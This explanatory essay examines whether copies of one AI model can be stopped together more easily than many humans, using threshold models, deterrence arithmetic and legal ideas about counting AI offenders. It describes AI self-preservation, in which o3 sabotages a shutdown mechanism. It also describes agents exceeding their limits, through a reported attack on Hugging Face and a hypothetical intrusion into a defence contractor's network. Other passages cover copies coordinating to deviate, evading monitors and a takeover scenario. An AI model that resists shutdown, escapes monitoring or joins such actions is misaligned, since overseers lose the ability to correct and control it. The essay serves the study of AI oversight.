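# Why copies of one AI model may be easier to sanction together than many humans

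## What is safety in numbers, and why might it fail for copies of one AI model?

Safety in numbers means that each rule-breaker's risk of punishment falls as the number of rule-breakers grows. When ten thousand people march in defiance of a ban, the police must find, arrest and charge them one at a time. If the police can make two hundred arrests in a day, a marcher picked at random has a one in fifty chance of being arrested. With only four hundred marchers, the chance would be one in two.

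Suppose ten thousand copies of one AI model are working on servers that a single company controls, and all of them start doing something the company has forbidden. Every copy produces its output from the same stored set of numbers, so the company can stop them all by no longer running the model, without having to identify each one. On the face of it, the ten-thousandth copy to misbehave is in as much danger as the first. Whether that is right depends on how developers run their models and on what exactly protects the marchers.

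A deviation is conduct by an AI agent that its overseers have forbidden or would forbid. A sanction is a measure that stops, restricts or reverts the agent afterwards. The overseer is whoever can impose the sanction, whether the developer, the organisation whose machines run the model, or a public authority. The term "sanction" does not imply that the agent feels punished.

### Weights, instances and versions

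A language model of the kind behind current chatbots and coding tools is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. To answer a request, a server runs the text of the request through the weights and produces a continuation. An instance, or copy, is one running use of the weights, with its own instructions, task and history. One instance may be fixing a bug in a payroll program while another summarises court filings, but both use identical weights and differ only in the text they are given. An agent is an instance that a surrounding program allows to act over many steps without a person's prompting, for example by running code or sending messages.

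Developers replace a model's weights from time to time. Each fixed set of weights they put into service is a model version, and a developer that keeps its old versions can go back to them. An overseer therefore has two blunt tools, shutdown and rollback. Shutdown stops a model from producing any more output. Rollback replaces the current weights with an earlier version, so the service continues with a model from before whatever went wrong. Neither has a close human counterpart. A government can imprison protesters, but it cannot restore a whole crowd's earlier opinions.

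Ten thousand is a realistic number of copies. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on its own use of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. (Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.) This is the company's own count, and it counts agents, not copies of one model. Some of the agents may run on different versions of Claude, in which case withdrawing one version would affect only some of them.

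The same figures give an idea of where human attention runs short. An automatic monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system looks at agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 go to a human. People who had to judge each agent individually would be in much the same position as the police at the march. Any advantage overseers have over copies must come from being able to act without judging each one.

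### Granovetter's crowd

The standard formal treatment of crowds like the marchers is a sociology paper, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It studies decisions with two options, such as whether to join a riot, where what each person gains or loses by joining depends on how many others have joined. The larger a riot is, the smaller the chance that the police catch any particular rioter. People differ in how much of this safety they need before they act, and in what they stand to gain. Granovetter combines these differences into one quantity, the threshold, which is the number or share of others who must join before a given person does. At that point, the person's gains from joining begin to exceed the losses. People with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and Granovetter calls them instigators. Respectable citizens, for whom an arrest would be a disaster, might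 have thresholds of 80 or 90 percent.

Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then raises one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that outcomes are poor evidence of what the individuals in a group were disposed to do.

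The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are at or below x. Everyone whose threshold the current crowd satisfies joins in the next round, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state what it takes for a cascade to reach everybody: at every size L short of the whole group, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. Granovetter's first crowd passes at every size, since L + 1 people always qualify. The second fails at L = 1, where exactly one person qualifies and that person is already rioting.

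Macy and Evtushenko doubt that one missing threshold would decide the outcome in groups of people who act a little erratically. They replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches a person's threshold, and they let people drop out again. A small amount of this randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to one missing threshold. It also let some groups start without enough instigators, and the effects grew with the size of the group. An overseer of tens of thousands of agents therefore probably can't count on a gap in the thresholds to halt a cascade.

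### Kuran's hidden dissent

Granovetter's rioters are visible, but Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, studied hidden dissent and why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and judged the Shah's position very secure; sixteen months later the monarchy was finished. Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people who dislike a government say in public that they support it, because honesty is risky while the opposition looks weak. Since everyone does this, nobody, including the government, knows how much dislike there is.

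In Kuran's model a person weighs the rewards and punishments that follow from a public stand against the discomfort of betraying a private conviction. Let x be the private conviction, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's, and let S be the share of society that the person expects to side with the opposition, with influential people counting for more. The person goes over to the opposition when

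F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F is the reputational benefit of siding with the opposition (unrelated to Granovetter's F), f is the reputational benefit of siding with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being true to oneself. As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so people with milder convictions start to find it worthwhile to speak out. Each person who does so raises S for those still silent. In one of Kuran's worked cases, the opposition has no open supporters, and it stays that way as long as people expect its share to be below 20 percent. If something pushes the expectation past 20 percent, support grows until it is unanimous.

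Enforcement also matters in Kuran's account. He attributes the start of the French and Iranian revolutions largely to a loosening of repression. The Shah had given the press more freedom and permitted open trials for civilians before military tribunals. These measures were popular, and they also made it easier for people to discover how many others shared their view.

### Two reasons why dissent gets cheaper

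In both Granovetter's and Kuran's models, open dissent gets easier as more people take part, but for different reasons, and the difference matters for copies of an AI model. In Granovetter's, rioting gets safer because enforcers can catch only so many people, so each extra rioter lowers the risk for the rest. Kuran's inequality doesn't depend on that limit. F rises with S because the members of a movement give one another company, social support and a sense of importance. Even if a state had a policeman for every citizen, dissenters would still draw strength from each other, though fear might keep their number small.

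A larger crowd can also support each protester by improving the chance of winning. Kuran leaves this out because he considers one person's effect on the outcome negligible, but other writers include it. The Baku Research Institute's *rationalist explanations of civil disobedience* includes the probability of success, which rises with turnout, in a protester's calculation. It has a separate term for the expected harm from repression, in which each person's risk of punishment falls as turnout rises.

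The argument about copies concerns only the overseer's capacity to sanction. If one decision can stop every copy, that capacity doesn't run out as more copies deviate. Agents that deviate together might still help each other by sharing information or access that one of them has obtained, and they might achieve something that no single agent could. A prompt shutdown would end this cooperation, but a late one might not undo what the agents had already done.

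In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023), an AI alignment researcher, imagines a future where AI systems run data centres and factories and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He compares this to a human revolt or coup, with two stable states. In one, each system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it does not. In the other, each joins a takeover because it expects the others to join too. He calls his conclusions somewhat speculative, and the talk contains no experiment. In such a world, every AI system that changes sides adds a rebel and removes an enforcer, which is worse for the overseer than an ordinary riot. The argument about copies therefore works only if the overseer can stop the copies without relying on them for enforcement.

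### The argument

Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The agents that deviate are instances of one model version, so they share the same weights.
2. Those weights run only where a single overseer can stop or replace them.
3. One decision by that overseer therefore reaches every deviating instance.
4. So an instance gains no protection from the number of others that deviate with it.

A separately stoppable unit is a group of agents that one overseer can stop with a single decision. The ten thousand marchers are ten thousand such units. If the first two steps hold, the ten thousand copies are only one, so their number doesn't affect their risk of being stopped, except that more copies misbehaving may give the overseer more chances to notice.

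Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole, and it combines ideas from separate literatures. The diluted risk of arrest and the threshold come from Granovetter, the hidden dissent and the mutual support from Kuran, and the comparison between AI systems acting jointly and a human revolt from Christiano. The claim that one decision reaches every copy is based on how companies run models.

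The four steps don't require AI agents to have thresholds or take notice of what other agents do. Whether they do either is an open empirical question. Being easy to stop is also different from being deterred. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* describes the classic theory, in which deterrence works because would-be offenders weigh the likelihood, severity and speed of a sanction before they act.

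Several conditions could still break the argument. Memory files, messages, credentials and scheduled jobs can all outlast the run that produced them, and this persistent state may let a later instance, perhaps of a different model, resume the work after a shutdown. The second step fails if more than one host (an organisation whose machines run the model) has the weights, because each host decides separately and the second may be slow or refuse. Fine-tuning, which trains a model's weights further, produces variants whose weights differ from the parent's. An order to withdraw the parent therefore does not obviously cover a variant, even if the variant has inherited whatever made the parent deviate.

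The remaining condition is that the overseer must be willing to act. A shutdown stops the copies that did nothing wrong along with the ones that did, and everyone who relies on them loses the service. A company that would readily withdraw a little-used model may hesitate for days over one that thousands of businesses rely on every day. If it hesitates long enough, the copies are safe again, but their safety then comes from the number of people who depend on the model and hardly at all from the number of copies that have deviated.

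## How does each copy's risk of being stopped change as more copies deviate?

A toy model illustrates how much the risk of being stopped differs between marchers and copies as more of them deviate. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real company's agents. Let N be the number of deviators, d the chance that the overseer detects any particular one, and K the number of sanctions the overseer can impose. Here, d is 0.01 and K is 100.

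Suppose the deviators are people. If the enforcers catch no more people than they can punish, everyone they catch gets a sanction, and each deviator's risk is simply d. If they catch more, K sanctions have to go round N deviators, and the risk is K/N. So each person's risk is

p = min(d, K/N).

This calculation uses the average number of detections and ignores luck. The two expressions meet at N = K/d, which here is 10,000. Below that size, a bigger crowd doesn't lower anyone's risk, because the enforcers can deal with everyone they catch. Above it, each person's risk is inversely proportional to the crowd's size. The marchers who defied the ban were in plain sight, so d was close to 1 for them, and each marcher's risk began to fall as soon as there were more marchers than possible arrests.

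Now suppose the deviators are N copies of one model, all controlled by a single switch. The overseer can stop them all by detecting just one, provided that it responds by withdrawing the weights. All N copies escape notice with probability (1 − d)^N, so the overseer detects at least one with probability 1 − (1 − d)^N.

| Number of deviators (N) | Risk for each person | Chance of detecting at least one copy |
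|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99996 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 (very nearly) |

If detecting one copy always leads to shutting down all of them, the last column is also each copy's own risk. That risk rises with N, while each human's risk stays level or falls.

At N = 100, a copy's risk of being stopped is already 63 times a person's. The human enforcers are still far below capacity, so the gap comes entirely from detection. Detecting one copy exposes the rest, as in a human conspiracy where one member can name all the others. Capacity begins to matter only past N = 10,000, and by 100,000 a copy's risk is a thousand times a person's.

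Granovetter's thresholds would be reversed under these conditions. A copy that cared only about avoiding shutdown would want as few other copies as possible to misbehave alongside it.

### When offenders respond to the risk

The formulas take N as given, but with people, N depends on the risk. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) works out what happens when punishment is scarce and would-be offenders know it. Kleiman's summary, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), starts with a classroom example. In a quiet class, the teacher can give her full attention to a boy who throws a spitball, and everybody learns that throwing spitballs isn't worth it. In a rowdy class, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the same boy gets away with it and the others learn the opposite. The same children and teacher can end up in either state, depending on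 chance events early on.

A two-person game shows how each person's risk of punishment falls when both break a rule. Obeying the rule costs Al or Bob $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15. The enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If one man breaks the rule alone, he is certain to pay $15. If both break it, each has a one in two chance of punishment, so the expected cost is $7.50, less than the $10 cost of obeying. Al moves first and can see that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too. So both break it, and the enforcer punishes one of them.

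If the enforcer can punish both men, each faces a certain $15 penalty for offending. Both therefore obey, so the extra capacity reduces the number of punishments to zero. The enforcer can get the same result without extra capacity by announcing that if both men offend, it will punish Al. Al then obeys, which leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so Bob obeys too. In principle, this works with a priority list of any length, because nobody wants to be the first offender on it.

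The same arithmetic gives a tipping point for larger groups. With K punishments and N visible offenders, the expected penalty is $15 × K/N, which drops below the $10 cost of obeying once N exceeds 1.5K. An enforcer with 100 punishments therefore loses control once there are more than 150 offenders. Kleiman and Kilmer conclude from this sort of tipping that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it pushes the group into the law-abiding state. Where extra capacity isn't available, enforcers can concentrate on a few offenders until those behave, then use the freed capacity on the next few. According to the paper's abstract (reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, 2009), these results come from game theory and simple simulations, and they depend on offenders being "sufficiently deterrable". The abstract adds that warning offenders beforehand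 helps. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) likewise finds that several stable levels of crime arise naturally when the authorities fix their enforcement resources in advance and can't expand them afterwards.

If one switch controls both Al and Bob, the overload disappears because a single sanction stops both. Offending together then costs each of them $15 instead of $7.50. But a shutdown also hits a copy that has obeyed. If Al has already broken the rule and the overseer is going to stop both, Bob loses $15 whatever he does, and obeying would cost him another $10, so he is better off offending too. If Al moves first and foresees this, he compares the $10 cost of obeying with the $15 cost of offending, and obeys. But if they move at the same time and each expects the other to offend, both will.

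A switch that stops every copy therefore keeps each copy's risk from falling as more copies deviate. It also removes any benefit from obeying while others deviate, because the obedient copies are stopped too. This matters only if copies weigh a shutdown the way Al weighs his $15, which remains an open question. To restore the benefit of obeying, an overseer would have to spare the copies that obeyed, which requires the copy-by-copy checking that the switch was meant to avoid.

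### Blind spots, reluctance and reach

The last column of the table is too favourable to the overseer in three respects.

Copies share their weights, so a monitor that misreads one copy's conduct may misread the same conduct in all of them. Each additional copy may therefore not be an independent chance of detection. Let b be the probability of a blind spot that hides every copy. When there is such a blind spot, having more copies deviate does not make detection more likely.

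The table also assumes that detection leads to action. Let w be the chance that the overseers act on what they find. And it assumes that the action reaches every copy. Let r be the share of copies it does reach. The average risk for a copy is then

w · r · (1 − b) · [1 − (1 − d)^N].

With b = 0.2, w = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the factors in front of the bracket multiply to 0.36, so each copy's risk can't exceed 0.36 however many deviate. When ten copies deviate, each has a risk of about 0.03. The risk rises to about 0.23 with a hundred copies and almost 0.36 with a thousand. That is a large reduction from near-certainty, but still far more than the 0.01 that each person faced, even though the human enforcers in this comparison have no blind spots and never hesitate. Once three or more copies deviate, each faces a higher risk than a person did.

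When a thousand copies deviate, doubling d barely changes each copy's risk, because the overseer is already nearly certain to notice at least one of them unless they share a blind spot. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.9, however, lifts each copy's risk from 0.36 to 0.65. Watching each agent more closely helps when a handful deviate, but when thousands do, the overseer gains more from closing shared blind spots and being ready to act.

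The value of w may change as N grows. Overseers may be more alarmed by a thousand deviating copies than by ten, which would raise w. But they may also find it harder to do without a model whose deviating copies are spread throughout their customers' businesses, which would lower it. Suppose w is 0.5 at a thousand deviators and halves with every tenfold increase. Each copy's risk is then 0.36 at a thousand, 0.18 at ten thousand and 0.09 at a hundred thousand. Copies are again safer when more of them deviate, even though the switch works as well as before.

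How far w must fall to make each copy safer depends on how many copies are already deviating. Between 10 and 100 copies, the chance of detection rises more than sixfold, so w would have to fall by a larger factor than that to reduce each copy's risk. Beyond about 500 copies, the chance of detection can barely rise further, so any further drop in w lowers each copy's risk almost proportionally. To match the human crowd, w would have to fall in proportion to 1/N, which means overseers would have to become ten times less likely to act each time the number of deviating copies grew tenfold.

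### Counting separately stoppable units

The comparison of people with copies is really a comparison of two extremes. Most groups of agents lie between them, and what places a group on the scale is the number of separately stoppable units, G. With G equal units, K decisions can stop a share K/G of the agents, or all of them if K is at least G. If the overseer has to detect each unit's misconduct separately, and there are no other limits, the risk for each agent is

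p = min(1 − (1 − d)^(N/G), K/G).

Setting G = N gives the formula for people, and G = 1 gives the formula for copies under a single switch. The values in between are as follows for 10,000 deviating agents and an overseer who can make 100 decisions.

| Units (G) | Agents per unit | Share that 100 decisions can stop | Risk for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | all | 1.00 |
| 20 | 500 | all | 0.99 |
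| 100 | 100 | all | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |

The overseer loses very little when G, the number of units, rises from one to twenty. The argument about copies therefore holds without a single switch, as long as G is small compared with the number of decisions the overseer can make in time. An overseer who finds a fault in one unit and suspects the other nineteen of having it too can do better than the table shows by stopping all twenty after one detection. A G in the thousands would make the overseer's job harder, in the same way whether the agents were people or programs.

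People can also have a low G. On 3 August 1981, nearly 12,300 American air traffic controllers went on strike. According to their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the walkout grounded about 35 percent of the country's 14,200 daily commercial flights. Within four hours, President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return or lose their jobs for good. About 875 went back, and the FAA dismissed about 11,400.

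The government also used the courts, but federal officials filed criminal complaints against only 22 officials of the controllers' union, in eleven cities. That was fewer than one striker in 500. The strikers were harder to prosecute than to dismiss because each was entitled to a separate case, which made them thousands of separate units. They were close to a single unit for dismissal, since they all had the same employer and it knew who had not turned up for work. G therefore depends on the sanction as well as the group.

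Mass dismissal was harder to handle at the appeal stage, because the Merit Systems Protection Board reviews federal employees' cases individually. MSPB's *Third Annual Report* (1982) counts over 11,000 controllers' appeals by early October 1981, on top of 7,349 from everyone else that year. GAO's *Merit Systems Protection Board* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the share of appeals the board's regional offices handled within their 120-day standard fell from 82 percent in fiscal year 1982 to 17 percent the next year. The board blamed budget cuts and the controllers' appeals. The controllers' numbers had helped overwhelm the institution that could have given them their jobs back. Only 440 won reinstatement.

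An earlier strike shows how much depends on w. In March 1970, as EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike* recounts, three thousand controllers stayed out for twenty days. The FAA fired 52 of them, later took back 46, and briefly suspended nearly a thousand. It could presumably have dismissed them all, as it could in the same kind of walkout in 1981. A striker's risk of dismissal was under 2 percent in 1970 and over 90 percent in 1981, when there were four times as many strikers. In 1981 the strikers had two days' notice of a sanction that could reach all of them at once, but only about 7 percent went back. The memory of 1970 may be one reason why so few took the ultimatum seriously.

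The FAA could go through with it because it had substitutes. About 3,000 supervisors directed traffic, and the armed forces eventually lent around 800 controllers. Airlines still had to cancel roughly half of their scheduled peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation carried out in August and September 1981, put the remaining capacity at 75 to 83 percent of scheduled airline traffic before the strike. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found the agency still about 700 controllers short of its goal of 18,300, though other causes may have contributed over the decade. A company that withdraws a model version can at least bring back an earlier one within its own data centres, and doesn't have to train each replacement separately.

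### The price of sameness

Copies are likely to go wrong together for the same reason they are easy to stop together. The blind spot b is one example. If twenty different models replaced the single one, each with its own independent 0.2 chance of a blind spot, a fifth of the agents would still be invisible to the monitors on average. But the chance that all of them are invisible at once would drop from one in five to about one in a hundred trillion. Real models share too much training data and too many methods for their blind spots to be independent, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, 100 decisions are enough to stop twenty units, so a modest amount of variety might give the overseer a good deal of protection with little loss of control.

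Sameness also affects how much warning an overseer gets. Granovetter's crowd of 100, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, grows by one rioter per round. It takes 90 rounds to go from 5 percent of the crowd to 95 percent, and an overseer can step in at any point during them. If there are instead ten people at each of the thresholds 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, the crowd grows by ten per round and the same stretch takes nine rounds. If all hundred have the same threshold, say 30, nobody acts until something convinces them that 30 others already have. Then all hundred act in the same round, so the overseer has no early stage to observe.

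Cascades also shorten in simulations where agents learn of one another's conduct only after a delay, down to a single step when the agents are identical. A round lasts as long as it takes agents to find out what the others have done, so agents that can read each other's messages will get through a cascade much faster than agents that work apart. Where thresholds vary, even instant discovery leaves some warning, because the cascade still has to move from the lowest thresholds to the highest.

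Copies of one model probably fall between the varied crowd and the identical one. They have the same weights, but each has read different things, which can change what it is willing to do. All of this also assumes that agents keep count of other deviators before they act, and neither the arithmetic nor the simulations are evidence that they do. Experiments in which models concealed their inclinations have mostly varied one model's own situation, such as whether it seemed to be under test, and have not varied how many others had already deviated.

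If a thousand copies did deviate together, the overseer would be almost certain to notice at d = 0.01, blind spots aside. But it would lose the chance to act while only a few copies had deviated and little harm had been done. Police who missed that chance would face a crowd too large to arrest. The overseer could still stop all the copies, but only after they had all begun to deviate, and the step that w represents would then have to happen quickly.

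A different kind of model, which EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published in 2026, brings in time and hiding. It divides the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI into two pools. Cooperative labour produces successors that are easier to oversee, while uncooperative labour produces successors that are harder to oversee and to correct. Both pools reproduce themselves, and some cooperative work "leaks" by accident into the uncooperative pool. Against this stands the machinery for detecting and fixing misbehaviour. If m is the accumulated stock of monitoring and e the accumulated stock of ways to escape it, the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that the monitors cover is

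O = m / (m + e).

Coverage limits the uncooperative pool only to the extent that developers fix what they observe, which they do at a rate ρ.

In the central case, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent that EleutherAI treats as high risk. About three times as much monitoring would keep it under 10 percent. So would a fix rate about six times higher, but even at extremely high rates the share stays near 8 percent, because developers can only fix what they have seen. In the toy model, b imposes the same kind of limit.

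The two models differ in how deviators affect one another's risk. In the toy model d and b are fixed, so another deviator can only add to the chance of detection. In EleutherAI's model, uncooperative labour works on evasion, so a larger uncooperative pool adds to e and lowers the fraction that the monitors cover. This concealment can make each deviator safer as the pool grows, even when sanctions are not scarce. In the toy model, the same effect would make b rise with N. If b rose from 0.2 to 0.6 with everything else unchanged, the ceiling on each copy's risk would fall from 0.36 to 0.18.

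This protection takes time to build up, because new deviators have to operate for a while before they can develop new ways to hide. In the meantime, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with the real amount. An overseer who acts during this period still has the advantage of the switch, but may lose it by waiting for certainty. A reassuring record is weak evidence in either case, since for every good path that EleutherAI sampled, there was a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's.

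EleutherAI's model doesn't test the claim about sanctioning capacity, because it has no limit on how much misbehaviour developers can suppress once they know how. EleutherAI lists this omission as a weakness and expects such limits to matter when the uncooperative pool is large. There is also little evidence for several of the most important parameters. The central case assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. If only a tenth of it does, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent.

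## Is it right to treat all copies of a model as one offender?

Stopping every copy of a model, including the ones that did nothing wrong, would be collective punishment if the copies were people. People usually object to collective punishment because it harms the innocent. In one American case, a grandmother lost her home in public housing because her grandson had sold drugs from their flat. In an economic analysis of such sanctions, Dillbary and Miceli (2023) argue that enforcers often act from self-interest or bigotry. Even enforcers who aim to deter wrongdoing discount or ignore the harm to the rest of the group.

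The legal scholar Daryl Levinson's *Collective Sanctions* (2003) defends punishing a group without assuming that the whole group is guilty. Members are often better placed than the police to identify and restrain the person responsible, and the threat of a shared sanction gives them a reason to do so. The grandmother might have known about the drugs long before anyone else. Enforcers also don't have to identify the culprit, and they can be sure the culprit is among those they punish.

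Those last two advantages also apply to copies of a model, but the policing argument applies much less well. An instance summarising court filings can't see what another instance is doing in a payroll program, and can't stop it. Copies working on a shared task could report each other, but a copy that did so would cause its own shutdown. If copies respond to that prospect at all, the threat of a collective sanction would discourage reporting, unless the overseer promised to spare the copy that came forward.

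The harm to innocents is harder to judge, because it isn't clear that ten thousand copies are ten thousand separate agents. The philosopher Marion Smiley argues that collective responsibility belongs to an undifferentiated whole, and is not individual responsibility shared among the members. On that view, a model could be responsible for something without each of its copies being partly to blame, but someone would first have to decide what counts as the whole.

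### Counting by instance, by model or by goals

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose owner lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on a GPT model, and sends out small agents based on Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because some of the agents used default passwords to get onto a defence contractor's network. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the copy of Claude that authorised the connection.

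If we count by instance, this story has eighteen Claudes, the original and its seventeen copies. If we count by model, it has one, but that one includes every other copy of the same version of Claude, and nearly all of those work for people who have nothing to do with the case. If we count by shared goals, we might group the Claudes with the GPT and Qwen agents that worked on the same plan. We might also separate some of the Claudes from each other, if their tasks put them at odds.

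Arbel and his co-authors, who are law professors and a philosopher, argue that how to count offenders depends on what the law is trying to do. To hold a person responsible for an AI system's actions, the law only needs to link each action to that person, which they call thin identity. But people can't foresee or watch everything their agents do, so Arbel and his co-authors also want sanctions that give the agents themselves an incentive to behave. This requires thick identity, which divides AI systems into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals. The goals matter because a sanction changes an agent's conduct only if it interferes with them.

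They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this has no effect on Betty, so the law has to find the right twin. Now suppose that both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both. (A Brazilian court faced something similar when a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was a child's father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.)

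Copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins. If they all pursue one project and it doesn't matter to any of them which copy completes it, only a sanction on all of them threatens the project. But an agent may have what philosophers call an indexical goal, one achieved only if that agent achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If each copy's goal is to complete its own task, shutting it down for another copy's conduct is like punishing Anna for what Betty did. Different instructions can divide copies further. Arbel and colleagues describe two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, and say it would be hard to predict whether the two would cooperate or compete.

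It is also hard to tell which case applies. A developer can copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or an instance's entire history. If it copies the entire history, there may be no fact about which copy is the original. An agent may keep running while its weights, instructions and history are replaced one by one, which can make it unclear whether it is still the same agent. Many instances exist only for minutes, and groups may contain models from several companies. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour, but two instances can behave alike for different reasons.

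### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal unit that would make it unnecessary to count the agents. It would be a company owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An agent with the A-corp's master key, a secret code that works as a signature, could act for the company and give other agents limited permissions. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. Each action would carry a signature that investigators could trace to the A-corp and its owners through a public register.

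The law would recognise no agent smaller than the A-corp, which therefore couldn't argue that one of its subagents had acted without authority. This is collective liability, and Levinson's defence of it suits an A-corp better than a whole model. Because a court can take the A-corp's money for anything an agent does with its credentials, the agents in charge have a reason to monitor the others and the power to withdraw their permissions. A-corps that trust the wrong agents would lose their assets, including the money they need to pay for computing. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to be groups whose members pursue much the same goals.

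No A-corp exists yet, so this is a prediction, and it depends on agents responding to the loss of resources. To support that assumption, Arbel and colleagues point to how current agents work around obstacles, and they invite sceptics to try an online simulation. An A-corp with few assets would also have little to lose. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for its owners, though courts could still hold the owners liable in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

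The proposal gives a reason against sanctioning a whole model to give agents incentives. Copies of one model might work for thousands of A-corps, and a single A-corp might use several models. Withdrawing the model would penalise every A-corp that used it, including those with clean records, while the offending A-corp could switch to a different model. Dissolving the offending A-corp would be better targeted, but the same weights would keep running everywhere else.

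That becomes a serious limitation if the fault lies in the weights. Thousands of A-corps might then break the law in the same week, each entitled to its own proceedings, and the courts would be as overloaded as the appeals board was after the controllers' strike. Dividing the copies into A-corps means that thousands of units must be stopped separately instead of one. A legal system built on A-corps would still need someone with the power to withdraw the model.

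### Emulations, clans and superorganisms

Writers on whole brain emulation discussed groups of copies well before language models became useful. A whole brain emulation would be software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. No such emulations exist, but anyone who had one could copy it cheaply, which raises the same questions about whether one copy is responsible for what another does.

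Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An owner could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Emulations that objected to deletion would be less profitable. Shulman thinks many people already hold views on which deletion matters little if close copies survive. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. He notes that the survey asked about a single successor, not about copies that exist side by side.

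Shulman imagines a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction, in which whichever strikes first destroys the other but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants in retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for a population of self-interested individuals, but no worse than routine deletion for a superorganism, which can replace its members as soon as it has the hardware. Shulman isn't writing about criminal liability, but his example implies that a threat to delete most copies of this sort would not deter them. An overseer would have to be able to shut down the whole line and keep it from restarting from saved states.

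The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that copies' values may drift apart as they adapt to different tasks, and that finding and removing the differences could be expensive. He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same coordination. An emulation could agree, before it was created, to start life with certain resources and to stop running when it could no longer pay its own costs. Each copy would then have its own debts and obligations, like a human worker. Hanson concedes that workers trained for the same range of tasks would probably be copies of one emulation, and would find it a little easier to coordinate.

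Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", which reproduce by exact copying. The copies descended from one person form a clan, and most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. In the chapter *Rules*, Hanson argues that weak enforcement in such a competitive world would select for cheats as well as for honest success, so ems should be especially keen to have laws that work. But a copy with an hour left to run has little to lose, whatever the legal penalty. This is a reason to hold something longer-lived responsible for the copy's conduct, and the clan is an obvious candidate.

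Language models are closer to Shulman's picture than to Hanson's in one respect. Copies of a language model keep the same weights, so they can come to differ only through the text in their histories, whereas copies of an emulation would learn from their work and gradually become different minds.

### From one copy to the rest

Shulman points out that a saved emulation has particular motives and loyalties, which its copies share at first, so tests on some copies are evidence about all of them. The same inference applies to language models, but it is weaker than it looks, because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next. Arbel and colleagues recount an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs but not in the other 21, even though the weights and set-up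 were the same. The model resisted less when the researchers asked it to allow "the machine" to be shut down, instead of "yourself". Similarly, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and the rest did not.

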